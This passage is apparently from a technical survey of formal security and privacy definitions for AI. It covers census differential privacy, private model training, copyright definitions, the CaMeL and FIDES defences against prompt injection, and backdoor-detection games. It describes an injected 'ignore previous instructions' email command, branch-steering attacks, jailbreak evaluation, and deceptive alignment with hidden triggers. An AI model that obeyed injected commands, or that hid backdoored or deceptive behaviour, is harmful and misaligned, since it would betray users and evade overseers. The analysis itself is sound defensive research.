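Earlier US censuses published exact counts down to the census block, and inhabited blocks have about 49 people on average. The Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) describes that precision as essentially the key to reconstructing people's records from the statistics. For 2020, the bureau kept state populations and the number of housing units in each block exact, and added noise to most other statistics.

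The Census Bureau then raised its privacy-loss budget, ε, to make the data more accurate. The first four test releases used a total ε of 4.5, and users found significant distortions in small areas and in figures on race and ethnicity, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*. The bureau aimed for the share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people to be within 5 percentage points of the enumerated value at least 95 per cent of the time. After more than 600 experimental runs, it raised the budget to 12.2, according to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). In June the Census Bureau (2021) approved a final ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, made up of 17.14 for the tables on people and 2.47 for those on housing.

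At ε = 19.61, the formula allows the adversary to guess wrong as rarely as once in 330 million tries. The Census Bureau spread the privacy budget over many figures, so each one revealed little, but the adversary in the definition sees all of them. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the protection people received at such high values of ε is "harder to know". The census shows that a large institution can use this definition, but the bureau used an ε at which the theorem gives little assurance.

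In June 2026 the US government banned the method from new official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which sets policy for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, forbids all "noise infusion", including older techniques such as swapping records between areas. Agencies must instead publish less detail (coarsening) or, as a last resort, withhold figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The 2020 results stand, but the bureau must redesign its plans for 2030.

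Coarsening has no comparable guarantee. Dwork and six co-signatories, in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), give an example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To avoid exposing any single firm, the government publishes only combined employee totals, including these three:

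- C, for the two breweries
- E, for the two publicly owned firms
- B, for the two South Bend firms

The North Bend brewery is counted in both C and E, and B is the total for the other two firms counted in them. The brewery's workforce is therefore (C + E − B)/2, and the remaining firms' figures follow once the government also publishes the North Bend total. Noise would make the answers inexact.

Dwork and her co-signatories attribute the ban to political interest and expect less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. One of them, the bureau's former chief scientist John Abowd, told NPR (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026) that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in redistricting data and that most mapmakers would probably find it unusable. The department told NPR that its order would maintain public confidence in the data. Its stated complaint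 concerns accuracy, and it did not need to show that anyone had won the privacy game, since people can abandon a sound and widely used definition because they dislike its effect on accuracy.

### A privately trained language model

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Google researchers trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, under differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes it as the largest openly released model trained this way.

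At each training step, the program takes a random batch of about 518,000 text sequences and calculates how each would change the model. It shrinks any change above a fixed size to limit the effect of any one sequence, then adds Gaussian noise to the combined update. Each of the 100,000 steps adds some privacy loss. Summing these losses would overstate the total, so the team used accounting software that calculates a tighter bound. The result is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. An adversary guessing whether a particular sequence was in the training data can be right at most about 88 per cent of the time.

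The team also tested whether VaultGemma copied its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training excerpts and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a continuation as copied if it matched exactly or differed by no more than 10 per cent. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some training text, but the team detected no copying by VaultGemma.

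The loss in ability is large. VaultGemma scored 51.8 per cent on ARC-E, a set of school science questions, compared with 71.3 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the scores were 11.2 and 39.8 per cent. The team puts VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

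The guarantee applies to each training sequence, not to each person or secret. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the team counts each resulting sequence separately. If a document fills one sequence and appears seven times, its bound is about ε = 14. A private fact repeated on many websites has even less protection. The guarantee is still broader than that of private fine-tuning, the common alternative, in which developers apply differential privacy only to the last stage of training. Anything the model memorised before that stage remains exposed.

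### Does confidentiality conflict with usefulness?

Villa and colleagues argue that a model cannot be useful if all its training data is protected in this way. They prove this for a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using n labelled images, assuming the training method treats the two label names alike.

Let p be the probability that the trained classifier labels a new image correctly. If someone swaps every label in the training set, the classifier learns the reverse, and gives the correct label with probability only 1 − p. Now swap the labels one at a time. After n swaps, the probability of a correct answer has fallen by 2p − 1. Let α be the best adversary's advantage in the guessing game, its success rate minus 1/2. A single swap changes one record, so it can move the probability by at most 2α, or the adversary could use the difference to win more often. Therefore 2p − 1 ≤ 2nα,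 which gives

p ≤ 1/2 + nα

Goldwasser and Micali used the same one-step-at-a-time method to prove their cipher secure. Cryptographers normally require an advantage so small that nα is still tiny. A classifier that met this standard would do hardly better than a coin flip.

The standard reply is that differential privacy hides single records while letting a model learn facts about the population. The VaultGemma Team likewise describes a model that learns general patterns without depending too much on any single document. The theorem's formula supports this reply. At ε = 1, α can be as high as 0.23, and with only three images the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. For a million images, the bound forces poor accuracy only if α is well below one in two million, which corresponds to an ε of about two in a million. Nobody trains models at such values. The smoking survey likewise gave an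 accurate rate at ε = 1 because a million small influences can add up to a clear signal even when each is hard to detect.

The theorem therefore shows that machine learning cannot adopt cryptography's requirement that an attacker's advantage be negligible. It doesn't show that differential privacy at the usual settings makes a model useless, and the claim that confidentiality and usefulness "fundamentally conflict" is too strong. They do conflict over information that appears in only one or a few records, because a model cannot both learn a rare fact reliably and hide whether the record containing it was present. VaultGemma's particularly low trivia score fits this explanation, though the test did not isolate the cause. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) addresses the related concern that private training may affect how often models make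 things up.

Villa and colleagues object that differential privacy treats every record as confidential when most need no protection. They suggest removing confidential data before training, treating it differently during training, or blocking it in the output. Their full security game, described in the section on harmful output, blocks it in the output by making confidentiality part of the test for an acceptable answer. All three options require someone to identify what is confidential, which Villa and colleagues recognise as another classification problem. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it protects every record equally.

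### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, tried to give copyright a similar definition. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model p with a "safe" model that its developers trained without access to the copyrighted work C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every such work C,

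Δ(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k

Here Δ measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, in bits. In the strictest version it is the largest value of log₂(p(y|x)/safe_C(y|x)) over all outputs y that p can produce. It follows that

Pr[p copies C] ≤ 2ᵏ · Pr[safe_C copies C]

for any one prompt. A model that never saw a long passage should almost never write it by accident. If its chance of doing so is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k = 20, the real model's chance is at most 2⁻⁸⁰.

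The formula resembles differential privacy but limits what the model outputs for each prompt, whereas differential privacy limits what the model as a whole reveals. Vyas and colleagues chose this weaker requirement because a few leaked bits may expose a medical diagnosis but are too few to copy a poem, and because copyright lets anyone reuse a work's ideas. The weaker requirement also needs no added noise. In their basic method, developers split the data so that each copyrighted work falls into only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1. A passage that only one model has memorised should therefore become unlikely.

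### How a near access-free model can copy

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can satisfy this definition and still reproduce their training data exactly. In one of his constructions, the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit, so its answers contain no information about any book. The real model answers the prompt "1" with the first bit of its training data, "2" with the second bit, and so on. Each answer has probability 1 in the real model and 1/2 in the safe one, a ratio of 2, so the real model meets the definition with k = 1. Each answer looks harmless on its own, but a user who asks enough questions recovers the entire dataset. Cohen shows that this remains possible for any k above zero, though a smaller k requires more questions.

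The definition fails because it doesn't compose across prompts. A differentially private model doesn't have this weakness, since its guarantee covers the trained model and every conversation with that model is only further processing of it.

Cohen's second construction attacks the method of splitting the data and needs only one prompt. Suppose the model trained on one half stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When a user enters that description, this model returns the work with probability one, while the other model gives the work a tiny but nonzero probability. The combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output and rescales. Every other output has probability zero in the first model, so the combined model returns the work with certainty. The method still satisfies its theorem, but only because the theorem lets k depend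 on the prompt, and k is enormous for this prompt.

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if one fixed user, who knows only a work's ideas, can extract copies from whatever dataset the developers used. The user cannot be to blame for the copying, because nobody knows the text of every possible dataset. He argues that any meaningful definition must exclude tainted methods, and near access-freeness does not. His examples are contrived, and he accepts that near access-freeness may offer useful protection in many natural settings. But a definition used to prove protection must exclude contrived cases too. Cohen also reports that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi induced copying in experiments with a variant of the original method.

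### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement definition borrows an idea from engineers who imitate a product in a "clean room", working from a description of what it does without seeing it. He compares the real world, where a user works with a model trained on the full dataset, with a clean room, where the same user works with a model trained without a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if the following holds for every user: if their chance of copying in the clean room is at most β, whichever work the developers leave out, then their chance of copying in the real world is at most κ. The definition covers the user's final product after any number of prompts. It gives no protection to someone who pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, because that person would copy in the clean room too.

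Differential privacy satisfies this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Removing a work then changes at most one record, so the user's chance of copying that work is at most about e^ε · β in the real world. Summed over the N copyrighted works represented in the data, the total risk is about e^ε · β · N. The proof works even though no computer can decide whether two works are substantially similar, because the privacy inequality holds for every set of outputs, including whatever set a court would count as copies.

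With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the factor e^ε · N is about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could keep β near 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹ the total risk is at most about 3 per cent, but at 10⁻⁶ the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. In Cohen's example, a writer who accepts a 10 per cent risk needs a β of about 10⁻⁶, but his formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹. He describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest because the risk grows with N.

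Golden data is also hard to obtain. A golden dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both, so developers would have to trace which works derive from which. Cohen agrees with his critics that nobody can realistically gather enough golden data to train a large general-purpose model from scratch, though he thinks it may be practical in some narrower settings.

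## Harmful output and injected instructions

Attackers misuse language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides a command in an email, web page or file, and a model carries it out when it reads the text while working for someone else. Villa and colleagues define one game that covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and tampering with training data, but its winning condition depends on a test that nobody can run. Other researchers treat prompt injection separately, using a narrower rule that a computer can check.

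### One game for many attacks

The game applies to chatbots, classifiers and agents. In an agent, a language model decides on actions, such as sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Each system has a learning phase and an inference phase. During learning, developers collect data and train a model on it in one or more rounds, for example general training followed by fine-tuning. During inference, the model receives a prompt and a context and returns a result. The prompt is the user's request. The context is whatever else the application supplies, such as the developer's instructions, stored files and tool output.

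The predicate φ(prompt, context, result) equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. In an example from Villa and colleagues, a user asks about their next meeting and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. An agent's result may also be a short program. For example, if a user wants a summary of unread emails, the first result is code that fetches the emails and calls the model again to summarise them, and φ must equal 1 for both the code and the summary.

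The system is p-complete if φ accepts the result with probability at least p for every efficient program that chooses the prompt and context without access to the trained model. The security game adds an adversary whose powers depend on which of four flags are set.

| Flag | What the adversary may do | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| inject_learn | Replace the training data in a given round | Poisoning public web pages that developers will collect |
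| see_model | Inspect the model after a given round | Studying an openly released model |
| black_box | Send the finished model trial queries | Probing a commercial chatbot |
| inject_infer | Choose the context | Hiding a command in an email |

The game then runs as follows.

1. The developers' program trains the model. In each round, the adversary inspects the model or replaces the data if the flags allow it.
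2. The adversary makes trial queries, if allowed, and then chooses a prompt. It also chooses the context if inject_infer is set. Otherwise the context is empty.
3. The model returns a result.
4. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result, unless a second predicate, ψ, classes the win as trivial.

ψ excludes cases such as an adversary who trains the model on claims that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can. The adversary always chooses the prompt, even though the user is innocent in a prompt injection. This does no harm to the definition, because an adversary can choose an ordinary prompt and put the attack in the context.

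The adversary's advantage is

Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.95, so the system may fail 5 per cent of the time with no attack. An adversary who wins 30 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If no permitted adversary has an advantage above ε, the system fails at most (1 − p) + ε of the time under attack. A small ε is therefore reassuring only when p is high. If p = 0.5, an attacker who makes the system fail 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of only 0.1.

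The baseline also has a flaw. Villa and colleagues describe completeness as performance without an adversary, but their definition covers every efficient program that chooses a prompt without access to the model. One such program prints a jailbreak copied from the internet. If that jailbreak works nine times in ten, p is at most 0.1, and an attacker who uses it has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For p to measure performance in ordinary use, as in the example above, the definition would have to restrict completeness to prompts from ordinary users and specify who those users are.

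Even with that repair, realistic values are far larger than cryptographic ones. An attack with a 5 per cent success rate works about once in 20 attempts on average, whereas Albrecht's example for ciphers required an advantage below 2⁻⁶⁴.

The flags cover outside attackers and suppliers of data but not an AI system with goals of its own, since Villa and colleagues define security as protection from malicious actors other than the model. φ would still reject a harmful result that such a model produced during the game, but a model that behaved well in the game and badly later would pass.

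### Dividing the work between two models

φ combines several requirements, so Villa and colleagues split it into parts, φ₁ and φ₂, and give each part to a separate module. Let φ₂ stand for helpfulness and φ₁ for harmlessness. A "creative" model proposes an answer that should satisfy φ₂. A "boring" model reads the prompt, the context and the proposed answer, and accepts or rejects the answer according to φ₁. If it rejects the answer, the user gets an empty result. The boring model's job should be easier, because it only has to judge an answer that it has been given.

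Their theorem states that the combination is complete and secure if both modules are. The proof turns any adversary against the whole system into an adversary against one module, by having it simulate the other module itself. If the modules are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, then

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

Two modules at 0.95 therefore give a combined guarantee of 0.90. Failure rates under attack also add. If each module also has ε = 0.05, each fails at most 10 per cent of the time under attack, and the combination fails at most 20 per cent of the time. With ten requirements, each with its own module at 0.95, the guarantee would fall to 0.5.

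The proof is a reduction that assumes two AI models each already withstand the adversary, whereas Goldwasser and Micali's proof reduced to a well-studied hard problem. This assumption is demanding for the boring model, which has to read text that an attacker may have written. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Villa and colleagues accept that the boring model may have to be about as complex as the creative one.

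The proof sketch also wrongly assumes that the combination fails only when one of its modules fails. If the creative model proposes an answer that is helpful but harmful, and the boring model correctly rejects it, neither module has failed, but the user receives an empty result, which is not useful. The bound holds only if φ accepts an empty result in this situation. If φ accepted empty results in every situation, a system that never answered would count as perfect.

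Some agents already divide the work like this. In Conseca, a language model writes a security policy for each task, using only trusted context, and ordinary software checks every proposed action against the policy. Villa and colleagues object that using one language model to protect another gives attackers a second target with the same weaknesses. They also point out that Conseca checks actions one at a time, so an attacker who controls the planning model could assemble a harmful plan from steps that each look harmless. Their own construction needs a boring model without these weaknesses, and they don't show how to build one.

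### Nobody can tell who won

Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable". No program can decide in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless, so nobody can run the game and determine who won. In the norm-bounded game, anyone can recognise a successful attack, even if finding one is hard.

The obstacle in Villa and colleagues' game, the lack of a program that recognises harm, is hard to remove. If developers had such a program, they could run it on every answer and block the harmful ones, which would solve most of the harmlessness problem. The game is therefore hardest to use when no such program exists, which is also when it is most needed.

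A definition can be useful even when nobody can compute its winning condition. Cohen's clean-room theorem, which rests on differential privacy, needs no computable test for copying. Villa and colleagues' composition theorem likewise holds for any φ, apart from the problem with empty results. In differential privacy, however, ε is calculated from the amount of noise in the training. The composition theorem needs p and ε for each module, and developers could obtain those only by measuring how often φ rejects results.

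Villa and colleagues define φ relative to the designer's objectives and accept that a company or government could choose a φ that reflects censorship or an alternative truth. Under such a φ, a model trained to claim that elephants can fly would be behaving correctly. This makes the framework general, but users would learn from a proof only that a system meets its designer's standard, which they may not share.

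Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these difficulties affect most research on attacks against language models. They consider problems with language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers, which are still mostly unsolved. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

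Rando and colleagues' main complaint about jailbreaks is that "harmful" content has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's answer for fixed phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful, which Rando and colleagues call circular. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and attackers can fool the judge too. A defence that contains a filter similar to the judge scores almost perfectly, because the filter removes the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful, but it may not stop harmful answers that both miss. Human judges are only a partial solution, because people without expertise cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

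They also find no natural limit on the attacker. A limit on pixel changes made some sense for images, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog should change the label. But a chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so the distance from an original prompt doesn't matter. Attackers can use role play, long conversations or strings of nonsense, and if they have the model itself they can retrain it. Some limit is still necessary, because a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output without revealing a weakness. Villa and colleagues address wins of this kind with ψ, but say little about how to compute it.

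Searching for attacks is also harder with language models than with image classifiers. Automated attacks such as projected gradient descent did better than people against image classifiers, but they work poorly on text because it changes in whole words or word fragments. Human experts still find the best jailbreaks, according to Rando and colleagues, so surviving automated attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections failed against attackers who adapted to each one.

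Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that researchers may have made problems harder only by moving from toy versions to real ones, and that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. They partly accept the second reply, but think that progress has been mostly on typical attacks and that the worst case has barely improved. They are right to separate the two when assessing security, because an attacker needs only one method that works. They recommend studying narrow, formally defined problems to gain scientific understanding, and judging demonstrations on vague problems by the practical danger they reveal.

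### A rule for injected instructions

Prompt injection is such a narrow problem. Rando and colleagues observe that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email, and that researchers can measure success directly. Costa, Köpf and colleagues give a typical case in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a command to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker.

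*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares injected instructions to a similar danger in operating systems. Operating systems mark areas of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that data an attacker writes cannot run as a program. A language model, however, reads its instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, train the model to ignore commands in them, or filter them beforehand, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can search for one that still works.

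*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates these measures from systems that enforce limits outside the model, such as CaMeL and FIDES. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, published CaMeL, one of the more principled defences. Carlini and Tramèr later co-wrote the pessimistic position paper. Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft.

Both systems are based on the rule that untrusted data must not determine which actions the agent takes. The rule can be written as a game in which the adversary writes all the untrusted data and wins if its text influences the choice of a consequential action. Deciding who won doesn't require judging whether the action was harmful. Attacks have no natural limit, but this no longer matters because the game lets the adversary write anything. Ordinary software can enforce the rule if it tracks where each piece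 of data came from.

FIDES keeps track of this with labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any one of them is. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read text based on both. Before each action, the software checks two policies:

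- The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of action and its details carry a trusted label.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data.

Developers can use the policies separately. On its own, the second policy doesn't stop an injected command from triggering a message, but it prevents the message from carrying secrets to people who shouldn't see them. Developers can relax the first policy for particular details, for example by requiring an email's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body.

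### How CaMeL and FIDES enforce the rule

A simple version of this scheme makes an agent nearly useless. Nobody can reliably trace which part of the input a language model used, so the software must treat the model's output as untrusted once the model has read anything untrusted. After opening one email from a stranger, the agent could no longer send messages or make payments.

CaMeL avoids this by planning the whole task before the system fetches any outside data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning model that sees only the user's request and writes a complete program, which an interpreter then runs. If a step depends on the meaning of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, whose answers fill in values but cannot alter the program. This guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the plan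 alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions.

FIDES lets its planning model choose one action at a time but hides untrusted text from the model. Costa and colleagues illustrate this with the task of reading three emails and creating a calendar event if one contains a meeting request.

1. The planning model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
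2. The planning model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software forces the reply to be yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the reply.
4. If the reply is yes, it asks the quarantined model to copy the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading the details itself.

Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule, since an untrusted email determined whether the agent created an event. Costa and colleagues therefore add the type of the data to its label, and a policy may let the planning model act on an untrusted yes or no because one bit is too short to contain a command. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the same idea to whole numbers and choices from a fixed list. The attacker can still influence which permitted value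 the agent receives. That matters little for a calendar entry, but a false yes could be costly if the agent is deciding whether to approve a payment.

The formal guarantee for secret data in FIDES is called explicit secrecy. It concerns two collections of stored data that agree in every public part but may differ in their secret parts. Any sequence of actions the agent takes on one collection must have the same effect on the public parts of the other. The comparison resembles the two-message test for ciphers, except that it holds the sequence of actions fixed. It therefore doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an agent writes to a supplier only when a confidential budget is large enough, the supplier can infer something about the budget from receiving the message.

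A stronger property, non-interference, would also rule out this leak, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent used a tool that might read secret data. Their model also omits timing and the size of network messages, as cryptographic proofs usually do.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Twenty succeeded against the best existing defence they tested, which asks the model at the start to discard tools it won't need. With the policies enforced, no attack succeeded.

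That zero depends on two decisions by Costa and colleagues. They labelled a kind of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were fitted to the benchmark. They also inspected and then excluded a few attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring still counted as successful. In these cases, the software had blocked the action, the policies permitted it, or the attacker had changed only the text of an answer. The experiment therefore confirms that the software enforces its policies, but not that the policies prevent everything a user would call an attack.

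The undefended agent completed far more tasks when there was no attack. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, again with GPT-4o. The last column is the percentage of tasks in which the right action depends on data the agent has to read first.

| Tasks | Undefended agent | Same agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
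| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

When the software enforces the policies on an ordinary agent, average task completion across the four groups falls from 84 per cent to 42 per cent. Hiding untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, recovers 8 points. With this model, that still leaves completion 34 points below the undefended system, though Costa and colleagues describe the loss compared with undefended systems as modest.

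A better model reduces the loss. Under the policies, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o, because o1 handled the variables more reliably. Current models would probably do better still. But no model can complete tasks that the rule forbids. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the behaviour that injection attacks exploit.

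*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun on the same benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the model react to results as it works, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison with an adapted version of CaMeL, so the results may not show CaMeL at its best. CaMeL's performance depends heavily on the set-up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so it needs an exact description of the format, which AgentDojo doesn't supply by default.

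Planning in advance is even harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for this by having a planner that never sees the screen write plans with many branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, which is more than one might expect but too little for most users' everyday work.

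### What the rule leaves open

Neither system prevents untrusted text from misleading the user. If an email contains an instruction to write an empty or false summary and the quarantined model follows it, the agent may still perform exactly the actions the user requested and deliver that summary. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default, though the user may act on them. A stricter policy could block every answer based on untrusted data, but then the agent couldn't summarise a stranger's email at all. The underlying reason, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, is that a model's output has to reflect the data if the model is to act on it. Deciding whether a summary reflects an email fairly or has been distorted by it again requires φ, a judgement about correctness and usefulness.

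An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for closing such notices. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the agent takes only planned actions. With text-based tools, policies on data can prevent some of these attacks, because "send an email to this address" has a definite meaning. A click at a certain point on the screen has no such fixed meaning, so Foerster and colleagues expect that defences for clicks can only lower the odds of an attack. They tested checks that compare the screen with the page's underlying code or ask a second model, and designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in each.

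The labels themselves may be wrong. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the untrusted descriptions of the transactions, but the planning model changed the password in response to a large amount, which was labelled trusted, and the policies permitted this. Whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could have triggered the change. Some organisations might also relabel documents as trusted after a filter finds no injection in them. Costa and colleagues warn that this can weaken the guarantee, since it would again depend on the filter.

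Costa and colleagues report that an earlier system by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao had a formal proof, but that its implementation let untrusted data indirectly affect the agent's plans. Combining agents creates a further problem, because protecting each one separately adds no limits on what they send to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents for this reason.

The rule also assumes that the planning model is not working against the user. Costa and colleagues count the model among the trusted components, but acknowledge that it can misread a request or take unnecessary actions. If the model had a harmful aim of its own, the software would still label its choices as trusted, provided the model had read only trusted data. Information-flow control protects a well-meaning agent from outsiders, but offers much less protection when developers or training data have already given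 the agent unwanted behaviour.

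## Hidden triggers in a trained model

A model can behave well on almost every input and badly on a rare one. Sometimes the cause is a backdoor, a change somebody made to the model so that it misbehaves on a secret input called the trigger. Ordinary training can also be the cause, because it improves average behaviour but gives no good guarantee about the worst case. Hilton (2024) makes this point in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, and worries particularly about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model works out whether it is in training and behaves well only while it is.

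Random testing will probably miss a rare trigger. But a one-in-a-billion failure will still occur about once in a service that answers a billion requests, and an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the failure at will. Inspecting the model may also miss the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

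Researchers at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley have tried two ways around this problem. One is a game in which the defender judges each input as the model receives it. The other is to estimate the probability of misbehaviour without waiting to observe any.

### The defendability game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. The attacker and defender agree on a class F of these functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

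1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a tampered function f* from F. It must give a different answer on the trigger, so f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee flips a coin and hands the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
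5. The defender reads the function's full description, draws as many labelled examples from it as it likes, and accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the tampered one. It also wins if f* breaks the rules in step 3. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with a probability of one half for guessing.

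A referee who holds both functions can compare them to tell who won. The defender has no untampered copy to compare against, and in practice neither does anyone who deploys a suspicious model.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and F contains the 1,000 functions that return 1 on exactly one number and 0 on the rest. Christiano and colleagues use a similar class to show what goes wrong if the attacker learns the trigger too early.

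Suppose the attacker learns that the trigger is 642 before choosing f. It picks an f that returns 1 on 642, and an f* that returns 1 on another number chosen at random. In the tampered case, the defender sees a function that returns 1 on a random number, together with an unrelated random input. In the untampered case, the defender sees almost the same thing, so it can do barely better than guessing at random. The attacker has in effect used a backdoored function as the original and a normal one as the tampered version.

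Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before the referee draws an input. Suppose it picks the function that returns 1 only on 17, and the referee then draws 642. The only function in the class that gives a different answer on 642 is the one that returns 1 there and nowhere else. The two functions differ on 17 and 642, so ε is 0.002. The defender now has a clue, because the tampered function returns 1 on the drawn input, while the original does so for only one random input in 1,000.

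### Catching a backdoor by voting

The defender can exploit this clue by relearning the function several times from small samples. With the numbers above, it proceeds as follows.

1. It draws 100 random inputs and labels them with the function it received.
2. From these examples alone, it predicts the label of the input it has to judge. In this class, it copies the label if the input is among the 100 and otherwise predicts 0.
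3. It repeats this with fresh samples until it has 25 predictions.
4. It rejects if most of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

If the defender has the tampered function and the input 642, a sample of 100 misses 642 about 90 per cent of the time, and the prediction is then 0. The majority prediction is therefore almost certainly 0, while the function returns 1, so the defender rejects. If the defender has the original function, the prediction matches the function's output unless the random input is 17. The method fails only when the input or the trigger is 17, so the defender wins 99.9 per cent of games.

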